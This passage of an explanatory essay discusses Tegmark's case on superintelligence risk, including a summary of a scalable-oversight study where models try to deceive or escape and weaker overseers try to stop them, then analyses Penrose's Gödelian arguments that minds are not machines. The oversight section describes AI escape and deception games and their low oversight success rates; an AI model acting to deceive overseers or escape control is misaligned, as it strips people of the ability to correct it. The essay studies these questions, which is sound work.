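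In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, which is one of the main proposals for keeping superintelligence under control. They measured each language model's general ability by its score in a public chatbot ranking that uses Elo, the rating system used in chess. They set models against each other in four games in which one tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. From the results they calculated how well a chain of oversight would work, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which would check a stronger one still.

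With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated chance that oversight would succeed was 51.7% in the best game, a debate before a weaker judge, and 9.4% in the worst, a simulation of an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened, which supports Tegmark. But the games differed a great deal, and in some of them general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so control seems to depend on how people arrange the oversight as well as on who is cleverer. The experiments were limited because the researchers told the models to misbehave, and because a model that describes an escape in a role-playing game might be unable to carry one out.

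This research gives Tegmark more standing to speak about AI than most physicists have. His earlier work on consciousness and on why deep learning succeeds is only loosely related to whether people could control a superintelligence, but the 2025 paper addresses the weakest step of his argument. He wrote it with three MIT colleagues who shared the main credit, so he was also working with others in the field, as Ballantyne recommends. He gained expertise on a narrow technical question, and the answer so far is less definite than what he says in interviews.

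### Is AI a new species?

Tegmark told Keating that superintelligent AI would be a new species, not just a tool. He described a species as an entity that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI can copy itself.

Biologists usually use "species" to mean a group of organisms that can breed with one another or that share a line of descent. A single organism that copies itself is not a species. Tegmark's description is closer to a definition of life, and a loose one, because it would include computer worms, which have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades.

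Copying a model also differs from animal reproduction. A model is a large file, and a program with access to another suitable computer can copy the file to it. But people still make the chips, electricity and building that the copy needs, whereas an animal's offspring grow their own bodies. Tegmark partly acknowledges this when he describes robots that might clear land, build factories and produce more robots. Such robots would reproduce in the full sense, but they don't exist yet. His other evidence was an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents noticed each other, cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and quarrelled. This is evidence of complicated social behaviour, which is irrelevant to his definition.

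The ability to copy an AI system's files matters whether or not the system is called a species, because an off-switch on one computer is no use if the system is also running on a thousand others. But copying doesn't imply the other traits that the word "species" suggests, such as an urge to survive, loyalty to one's own kind and competition with other kinds. Evolution gave animals many of these traits over a very long time. A machine might acquire some of them because they help it reach its goals, as Omohundro argued, but then the danger comes from the goals, and calling the machine a species adds nothing to that older argument. In its own declaration, the institute treats replication as a design choice and says that companies must not design AI systems to be able to replicate themselves.

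### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues proposed calling the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant," after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before supporting the first atomic test, Compton supposedly calculated the chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant before they build a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted by PC Gamer.

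At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that might make more of them fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss it with Compton. In 1946, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in a secret report. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the report.

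The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air's electrons radiate energy away as x-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. The physicists could calculate the loss from known laws, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They estimated this from the size of the nuclei, choosing assumptions that made fusion more likely than they expected, and the loss was still larger than the gain. The ratio of loss to gain, which they named the safety factor, fell at higher temperatures to "only about 1.6", according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, but a fire would have needed a ratio below 1. In the early 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion with an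 accelerator and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

This was possible because the physicists knew the mechanism they feared and the laws that governed it, they could make deliberately pessimistic assumptions where they lacked data, and others could later check the least certain number in a laboratory without setting off a bomb.

However, the report contains no probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent traced Compton's number to a magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent couldn't see how any calculation had produced such a figure, and asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied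 through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The Compton constant is therefore named after a number that probably nobody calculated. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times Kent's.

AI has no equivalent of the comparison between fusion and radiation, because no one has found a process that limits a misbehaving AI as reliably as radiation cools hot air. The nearest thing to a law is a scaling law, an empirical formula giving a model's error as a power of its size, training data or computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says such formulas have held over a millionfold range of model sizes, but warns that they are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and may fail at scales nobody has tried. They predict how well a model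 will perform but not what it will try to do.

Engels and colleagues hope to estimate the constant by repeating their experiments in more realistic settings, but they have not yet given a value for it. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's own figure is 90%. That is close to the failure rate in the two hardest of the four games, but the games can't show how a real superintelligence would behave. The paper also cites Amodei's estimate of 10–20% and the view of others, such as LeCun, that the probability is close to zero. These numbers are opinions, which show how much experts disagree but can't serve as a safety factor.

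The paper includes one useful formula for repeated risks. Suppose people face the same danger at intervals of length τ, and each time have a probability p of permanently losing control. The chance that they are still in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ), which falls to one half after τ × log(½) / log(1 − p). If p is 10% and the danger comes once a year, they have an even chance of losing control within about six and a half years. If p is 1%, the period is 69 years. The formula assumes that the danger never changes, although people might learn from narrow escapes and the machines might get stronger. But it shows that a risk that sounds acceptable once may be unacceptable when taken repeatedly.

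Asking companies to calculate their own constant is also a problem because they have a stake in the result. Kent's paper was mainly about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Four physicists, including Wilczek, reviewed the danger and found good theoretical reasons to rule it out. But they also called a margin of error "comfortable" when, under one set of assumptions, their evidence showed only that the risk was below about one in 10,000. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent concluded that people should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and that the debate should include experts who have no stake in it. An AI company's stake is much larger than those physicists' was.

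### Objections and replies

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and writer, contrasted superintelligence with the atomic bomb in a talk to web developers, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), nearly a decade before Tegmark proposed the constant. He said that the Los Alamos physicists trusted their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood, whereas the case for a runaway machine intelligence depends on a long list of premises. On this view, the danger is too speculative to justify stopping AI development.

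Tegmark replies by comparing AI to an asteroid. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he wrote that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. People would probably launch a mission to deflect an asteroid that posed such a threat, he argued, but they have met the danger from AI with denial, mockery and resignation. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while the 10% summarizes researchers' beliefs. But he is right that people don't need a precise probability before they take a danger seriously. Teller's worry was also speculative in 1942, and the physicists responded by investigating it.

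Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI is already doing. The institute's record is a reasonable answer. It has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2017 and against deepfakes since 2024, and Tegmark briefed members of Congress on deepfakes in April 2024. In October 2023, it joined the youth network Encode Justice in asking for three policies on "present harms and emerging threats", and much of the 2026 declaration is about children, jobs and privacy. The letters may still have drawn attention away from other problems, since newspapers gave far more space to extinction. But several of the proposed remedies would address both present and future harms. For example, a law that made companies liable for the harm their systems do would apply to a chatbot that endangers a child and to one that escapes human control.

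InternetUA mentions a more cynical version of the complaint, that corporations use apocalyptic language to lobby for strict rules that would block cheaper open models. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't explain Tegmark's campaign well, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign a statement that would have stopped their most ambitious work.

The hardest objection is that nobody could enforce the requests. The pause letter relied on the goodwill of companies that were racing one another, and it failed. Tegmark now wants legislation. In a February 2026 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. He also hopes that if several companies calculated the Compton constant in the same way, the results would create the political pressure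 for such laws. Russell instead defends the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, of the kind people might expect for any technology whose developers say it could kill everyone.

Both replies leave practical problems unsolved. A regulator would have to decide whether a system was likely to become superintelligent before anyone had built it. The statement provides no test for this and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Hinton thinks people will probably lose control of superintelligence, while LeCun thinks the chance is negligible. As long as they disagree this much, there is no broad consensus that it would be safe, so a temporary prohibition could last indefinitely.

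## Roger Penrose's first argument that minds are not machines

Hawking and Tegmark both assumed that a brain is a kind of computer, so that a better computer could outthink it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose argued instead that human thinking is not computation, because mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer could reach. Penrose is a physicist, but his argument relies on a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had already used the theorem for the same purpose. According to Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, most philosophers and logicians find neither man's version fully convincing, though they disagree about what is wrong.

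### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that generate theorems mechanically. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers. It has a symbol S for "the next number after", so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. The second axiom turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0. Someone who didn't know what the symbols meant could still check the proof, because every step follows a rule about symbols.

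A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including 0 = 1.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an endless tape for 0s and 1s, a finite number of internal states and a fixed list of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol, and the instruction for that symbol and the machine's current state determines what it writes, which way it moves, what state it enters and whether it stops. According to the very widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, some Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

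For every formal system there is a Turing machine that prints its theorems one after another, and every machine that prints mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system. Lucas and Penrose set out to refute mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine could produce everything the human mind can prove.

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. For each such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence."

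Arithmetic is about numbers, not sentences, so Gödel first gave every finite string of symbols its own number, called its code. Every formula and proof is such a string, so each has a code. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code x" becomes a relation between two numbers that anyone can check by calculation.

He then needed a sentence that refers to itself. Make a numbered list of all the formulas that describe an unspecified number n. One of them is "F does not prove the nth formula on this list, applied to n." This formula has its own place on the list, say the kth. Applied to k, it becomes the claim that F does not prove the kth formula applied to k. But the kth formula applied to k is this very claim, so the claim is true exactly if F does not prove it. This is the Gödel sentence G(F), and Gödel's reasoning about it goes as follows:

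1. Suppose F proves G(F). Then a proof exists, and it has a code number.
2. F can confirm by calculation that this number is the code of a proof of G(F). So F also proves the statement "F proves G(F)."
3. That statement is the negation of G(F), so F is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F).
5. G(F) means just that F does not prove it. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) is true.

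Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

### How Lucas and Penrose argued

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, turned the first theorem against mechanism:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a finite number of initial assumptions and kinds of operation, so it corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F).
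3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind, and mechanism is false.

If a critic responds by building G(F) into the machine, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his argument. He compared the argument to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine. He accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly every other respect, and he was not trying to show that minds are better than machines.

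Turing had discussed this kind of argument in 1950. He pointed out that people also get things wrong, and that beating one machine is a "petty triumph" because it isn't a victory over all machines at once. Human error is a bigger problem for Lucas than the second point, which he answered well. Mechanism requires a single machine that matches the mind, and he offered to rule out each candidate in turn.

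Penrose thought Lucas's argument was incomplete. In a summary of his book, Penrose (1990) granted that a mathematician who was running a formal system might have no means of knowing which one it was, or that it was valid. He therefore considered mathematicians as a community:

1. Suppose that mathematicians judge what is true by following algorithms (step-by-step procedures), perhaps without knowing it.
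2. A correct argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it. So their algorithms all amount to one formal system F.
3. If mathematicians could know that F was their system and that it was valid, they would also know that G(F) was true. But F does not prove G(F), so F would not be their whole system after all.
4. So F must be so complicated or obscure that they can never know it is valid.
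5. But mathematicians don't submit to obscure rules. They accept a proof because they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious.
6. So there is no such F, and mechanism is false.

Penrose called this "as blatant a reductio ad absurdum as we can hope to achieve" short of an actual mathematical proof. He concluded that consciousness lets people see mathematical truths by some means that isn't an algorithm. Because he believes the mind depends on the physical brain, he inferred that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He expected to find this physics where quantum theory meets gravity.

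### Where the arguments fail

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised the argument in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*. No computer working within the formal system F can prove the Gödel sentence G(F), but people can just "see" that it is true, since if it were false, F would prove it, "which is absurd". The mistake is to assume that F is consistent, since an inconsistent system does prove false sentences. A mathematician can establish only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true.

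F proves that conditional too, because Gödel's five steps use only elementary reasoning about code numbers, which F can reproduce. As Cheng explains, F even proves that G(F) and the consistency of F are equivalent. So far the person has done nothing the machine can't do. To do more, the person must know that F is consistent, and must know this for whatever system matches human reasoning.

Lucas (2003) recalled in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection when Lucas first described the argument to him in a Princeton bar. Lucas pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved Peano arithmetic consistent using principles from outside it. But Peano arithmetic covers only a fraction of mathematics, and one can also ask whether Gentzen's principles are consistent.

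In a commentary printed with Penrose's summary, George Boolos, a logician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was willing to grant that people can see that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He denied that they can see this for ZF, the standard theory of sets, which can represent almost all of mathematics. Gottlob Frege had also trusted his axioms, until a letter from Bertrand Russell in June 1902 showed that they led to a contradiction. Boolos asked how anyone could be sure that nobody will find a million-page proof of 0 = 1 in ZF two hundred years from now.

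Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, showed how much people would need to know if the argument requires them to judge the consistency of every system they are given. One example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain test that a computer can carry out. If the hypothesis is false, some number fails the test, Peano arithmetic can confirm the failure by calculation, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. The enlarged system is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. No Turing machine can decide for every formal system whether it is consistent, so anyone who assumes at the start that the human mind can do this is already assuming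 that mechanism is false.

Turing's remark about human error suggests that people may be inconsistent machines, a possibility Putnam also raised with Lucas. This gives the mechanist another reply, because Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, which proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a good reason to think that people aim at consistency, but it doesn't show that they achieve it. Lucas himself allowed that human reasoning might contain a contradiction so obscure that nobody had found it. His last defence was that people must assume their own consistency if they are to think at all, but this doesn't mean they know they are consistent.

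In the later paper, Lucas tried to put the burden on the mechanist by asking whether the proposed machine could prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist said yes, the machine was inconsistent and not worth discussing. If the mechanist said no, Lucas would know that the machine was consistent and that the Gödel sentence was true. But a mechanist who says no has already asserted the Gödel sentence, which means only that the system does not prove it. Lucas would have learned this truth from the mechanist, who could just as easily program it into another machine. The mechanist might also honestly answer "I don't know", and the machine could still match Lucas's mind exactly.

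The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might not be able to work out which system they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he thought Lucas had shown at most that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or any system that does is too complicated for them to comprehend. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence. They might well help him write it down, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers saw no paradox in people being unable to know this about a system that might be as complex as the brain.

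Penrose's fifth step was meant to exclude Benacerraf's second possibility, but it doesn't. Jeremy Butterfield, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote in another commentary on Penrose's summary that a machine too complex for anyone to survey is compatible with rigorous standards of proof. People can check a proof one simple line at a time without understanding the billions of neurons they use to check it. Boolos made the related point that when mathematicians agree to accept a new theorem, they may see only that it follows from the rest of mathematics, not that the rest of mathematics is true.

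In his response to the commentaries, which Lucas quotes, Penrose said that all his critics on this topic had missed the point in one way or another, and he blamed himself for not explaining things more clearly.

### Gödel's weaker conclusion

Gödel was more careful than either of them. In a lecture in December 1951, he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. He meant that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle these problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations.

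The conclusion concerns absolute provability, which means provability by an idealised human mind, not tied to any one formal system. Suppose that such a mind proves only truths, and that some machine with formal system F produces exactly what the mind can prove. Then F is consistent, so G(F) is true and F does not prove it. The mind therefore can't prove G(F) either, nor can it prove the negation, which is false. So if the mind is a machine, G(F) is a problem it can never solve, and if there are no such problems, the mind is not a machine. The mind might also surpass every machine and still have problems it can never solve.

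Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think he could prove either belief. He accepted that a theorem-proving machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition. In that case, he said, people would not know exactly how the machine was specified, or would not know that it worked correctly. He expected that people could prove the mind is not a machine once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that can apply to themselves, such as truth.

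### What Reinhardt and Carlson proved

Two logicians, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, later showed why arguments like Lucas's keep falling short. They worked with explicit principles about what an idealised mind can know, which Koellner sets out:

- It knows every truth of pure logic.
- If it knows one statement, and knows that a second follows from it, then it knows the second.
- Everything it knows is true.
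- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

The framework also includes Peano arithmetic and standard axioms about truth. These are generous assumptions. Some truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and the idealised mind knows those as well. The generosity helps Lucas and Penrose, because the more the mind knows, the easier it should be to show that no machine can match it. Reinhardt proved that Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these principles. He and Carlson also tested three versions of mechanism to see whether adding them would cause a contradiction:

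| Version of mechanism | Compatible with the principles? | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does this | Yes | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be its match | No | Reinhardt |

A mind could be a machine, and could even know that it is a machine, without being able to know which machine it is, just as someone can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked this distinction. Gödel's theorem refutes the claim that people could identify a particular machine as their exact match, but a mechanist doesn't need that claim.

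Reinhardt's first result shows that these principles alone cannot refute mechanism. If they could, adding mechanism to them would produce a contradiction, and it does not. Any version of the 1961 or 1989 argument therefore needs a further assumption to succeed. Gödel's theorem and these principles leave open the possibility that people are machines, but the result gives no reason to believe that they are. Penrose tried to get around the difficulty with a new argument, published in 1994, which requires a less restricted notion of truth.

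## Penrose's second argument and what logicians proved about it

Penrose published the new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He placed it towards the end of a long chapter and summarised it in an invented conversation between a robot mathematician and its maker. Nine commentators discussed the book in the electronic journal *PSYCHE*, but only Chalmers examined the new argument in detail. In his reply, Penrose (1996) said he was puzzled that the others had missed what he regarded as the core of his case.

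### The argument

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Penrose uses "I am F" as shorthand for the claim that the formal system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. The mathematician in the argument has no idea whether this claim is correct, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
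3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, the added statement is true, and a sound system remains sound when it gains a true axiom. So F′ is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent. So, by Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established a conditional: if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, including this conditional. F′ contains everything in F and also the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
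7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any formal system, so mechanism is false.

The simplest objection to the 1989 argument was that nobody can tell whether a formal system as complicated as a brain is consistent. The second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F. The mathematician infers that F is sound from the supposition "I am F" and from trust in human methods of proof, so it doesn't matter how obscure F is. It also doesn't help to reply that people can't find out which system they are, because "I am F" is only a supposition.

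In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers found that the argument lacked the obvious flaws of earlier arguments, although it seemed to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". He restated it with the stronger supposition "I know that I am F". He thought even that version would be bad news for AI, because it would mean that people could never discover, by studying the brain or in any other way, that they were a particular formal system.

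### Errors, ideal mathematicians and real ones

In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman went through the book's logic page by page and found many mistakes. For example, Penrose had written that a consistent system stays consistent when its own Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample starts with Peano arithmetic and adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The result is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the axiom. But adding the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system makes it inconsistent, because that sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom.

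Feferman thought such errors "should give one pause" but did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections and had already fixed the most important error in later printings. He explained that searching the literature had never been one of his strengths, and that he had thought through the main arguments on his own.

Feferman was convinced of "the extreme implausibility of a computational model of the mind", but said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He thought a formal system was a reasonable model of a finished proof but a poor model of how people find one. A machine could generate every possible proof in turn until it reached a given theorem, but mathematicians rely on rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, and check the proof afterwards. This describes mathematicians well, but it doesn't refute mechanism as Penrose defined it.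 That definition concerns only what people can prove, not how they prove it, and insight and blind search could lead to the same theorems.

Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, asked what this meant for AI. The star in the title is the mark Penrose's imaginary robots attach to statements they consider beyond doubt. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, pointed out that human mathematicians have no such mark. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one exposed its flaw until 1890. McDermott therefore called Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound "correct but harmless to AI research". He saw the aim of AI as a program as good as human mathematicians and just as fallible.

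McDermott also rejected the second step of the new argument. A program follows exact rules, but these determine what the computer does next and need not be rules of valid inference. He imagined a program that answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", but answers any other statement P with "P and not P". In a formal system, a single contradiction would make every statement provable, but this program is still right about the earth. If shown a program that embodied his own mind, he would expect some of its conclusions to be wrong.

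Penrose replied that errors can be corrected, and that he was concerned with what mathematicians can in principle see to be true. In the book he had tried to filter out mistakes by imagining every possible version of a robot mathematician, in every possible environment, and letting them vote. McDermott objected that mathematicians need colleagues, and perhaps a beloved third-grade teacher, so the computer would have to simulate those people too and eventually billions of copies of the universe, and nobody could then show that the majority was always right.

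Penrose's appeal to an ideal mathematician makes the argument harder to refute but less relevant to AI. He conceded that it might seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He asked how a mere computation could strive for such an ideal, which is a fair question but doesn't prove that it can't. His claims about the ideal mathematician don't rule out machines that match every real one.

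### Certainty about one's own soundness

Chalmers accepted the idealisation and was willing to grant that people are fundamentally sound, but he objected to the assumption that they are certain of it. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he adapted a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to show that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption "I am F".

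Imagine a reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic, accepts the consequences of its beliefs and knows what it believes, where "believes" means "holds beyond doubt". Gödel's method of constructing sentences that refer to themselves provides a sentence G that means "The reasoner does not believe G." In symbols, with B for belief, G ↔ ¬B(G). The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe that it believed G.
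2. But because of what G means, it would also believe that it did not believe G. It would therefore believe a contradiction.
3. The reasoner can work this out for itself. If it is certain that it never believes a contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe G.
4. That conclusion is G itself. So the reasoner now believes G and, by the first two steps, believes a contradiction.

The proof doesn't mention computers or formal systems, so even a mind that surpassed every machine would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. He thought Penrose should have rejected the assumption that people can be certain they are sound, rather than "I am F". On this view, people may be sound but can't know it beyond doubt.

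Penrose thought this "far too drastic", since mathematicians plainly do trust their methods of proof. In his view, the contradiction arises only when they extend that trust to every kind of statement. He therefore limited the argument to P-sentences, his term for statements that a particular computation never stops. Gödel sentences are P-sentences, because G(F) is equivalent to the claim that a search for a contradiction in F would never stop.

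As an example, Penrose described a being that announces a P-sentence if and only if the sentence is true. The being can reflect privately that all its announcements are true without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence G is not a P-sentence and so the being never has to announce it. He compared this to set theory, where mathematicians can safely reason about sets of sets but get a contradiction from the set of all sets.

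The example shows that a restricted kind of self-trust can be consistent, but the restriction also blocks the argument it was meant to save. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, considered the looser restriction to all sentences of arithmetic and found that two steps would no longer be legitimate. The first goes from the soundness of F to the soundness of F′, which requires "I am F" to be among the sentences covered. The second treats the conditional about G(F′) as something the mind has proved. "I am F" and the conditional are both about what people can prove, so neither is a sentence of arithmetic.

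Penrose added that the new argument wasn't his own main reason for rejecting mechanism. As a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952–53, he sat in on a logic course. Until then his views had been close to what people now call strong AI, and the simple version of Gödel's argument was enough to change his mind. He found it curious that his critics assumed the argument must contain a flaw and disagreed only about where it was. He also said he would like a professional logician to comment on this reasoning, and several have since done so.

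### Which principles of provability and truth are consistent

By 2006, when the logician Per Lindström published his second paper on the new argument, logicians commonly agreed that it was inconclusive, but they were less clear about exactly why. To find out, they had to state what the idealised mind's absolute provability is supposed to involve. The argument relies on two principles:

- Whatever is absolutely provable is true.
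- Whatever has a proof is absolutely provable, and this includes anything proved with the help of these principles.

The first gives the soundness of F in step 2. The second justifies counting the conditional, in step 6, among the things the mind can prove. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that the two are inconsistent if they apply to every sentence, though both seem harmless. A contradiction follows from the sentence "This sentence is not absolutely provable." If it were absolutely provable, it would be true, and so not absolutely provable. Therefore it is not absolutely provable. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so it is absolutely provable. Stern credits Chalmers and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro with noticing this inconsistency in Penrose's assumptions.

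Reinhardt and Carlson had avoided the problem because no one can write such a sentence in the language they used. The word "true" needs a similar precaution because of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems true if it isn't and untrue if it is. Alfred Tarski solved this by applying "true" only to sentences that do not contain the word. Logicians call this typed truth, and they call a notion without the restriction type-free.

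Typed notions are too narrow for Penrose because his argument has a mathematician reflect on the truth of everything the mind can prove, including claims about truth. Stern, citing Shapiro, argues that a hierarchy of notions, each applying only to sentences about the notions below it, would have the same problem at every level and would never let Penrose draw his general conclusion.

Stern also rewrote the argument line by line and found that it needs several assumptions about truth, including that whatever follows from truths is true and that "true" works normally for arithmetic. These assumptions produce a contradiction when combined with the rule that anything one can assert is also true. Restricting the rule to sentences without the word "true" didn't help, because the principles about absolute provability then produced a contradiction. He called the argument "simply incoherent". This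 is a stronger criticism than doubting a premise, because the same premises would also prove that the mind *is* a machine.

### Koellner's system

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) looked for a consistent setting in which truth and absolute provability are both type-free, so that Penrose's argument could at least be stated. He used the system DTK, based on a theory of truth by Feferman. DTK distinguishes determinate sentences, such as those of arithmetic, from indeterminate ones, such as the liar sentence. Someone who has proved a sentence may conclude that it is true or absolutely provable only if it is determinate. On Koellner's analysis, Penrose breaks this rule twice, when he treats "I am F" as true and when he treats the conditional as absolutely provable.

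Koellner then proved how Gödel's either-or conclusion and each of its halves fare in the system:

| Claim | Status in DTK |
|---|---|
| Either the mind surpasses every machine, or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both | Provable |
| The mind surpasses every machine | Neither provable nor refutable |
| Some problems are absolutely unsolvable | Neither provable nor refutable |

Strengthening the principles about absolute provability doesn't change the last two results, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either. His results go further than Reinhardt's and Carlson's because Penrose can no longer answer that the language is too poor to express his reasoning. Mechanists can't prove their thesis in DTK either.

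Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, dispute part of this. They hold that one can interpret the two offending sentences in terms of arithmetic, which would make both steps legitimate. But even then, they found, the argument does not rule out a formal system that can derive all the arithmetical truths people know. It shows that if there is such a system, people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system can't derive. A machine could therefore still match people throughout arithmetic, where Penrose had claimed to find the difference.

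### A proof from the liar sentence

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, showed that the kind of proof Gödel had hoped for exists under one well-known resolution of the paradoxes about truth. This resolution is a theory of truth called KF, after Saul Kripke and Feferman, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended it at length. The proof uses three principles: whatever is absolutely provable is true; if "A or B" is true, then A is true or B is true; and from the claim that a sentence is true, one may infer the sentence itself. KF avoids the liar paradox by not allowing the reverse inference for every sentence.

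Let λ be the liar sentence, which means "λ is not true." The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the sentences that are absolutely provable.
2. F includes ordinary logic, so it proves "λ or not λ".
3. That sentence is therefore absolutely provable, and so it is true.
4. So either λ is true or "not λ" is true.
5. If λ is true, then not λ, since λ means that λ is not true. If "not λ" is true, then again not λ. So in either case, not λ.
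6. But "not λ" means that λ is true, and from this λ follows. This contradicts step 5, so there is no such system F.

Every step is valid in KF, and nobody has to know which system F is or whether it is consistent. Anyone who accepts KF and agrees that every candidate machine must include ordinary logic has to accept the conclusion. Koellner does not make the second assumption, because he counts any program that prints sentences as a candidate, and such a program need not print "λ or not λ".

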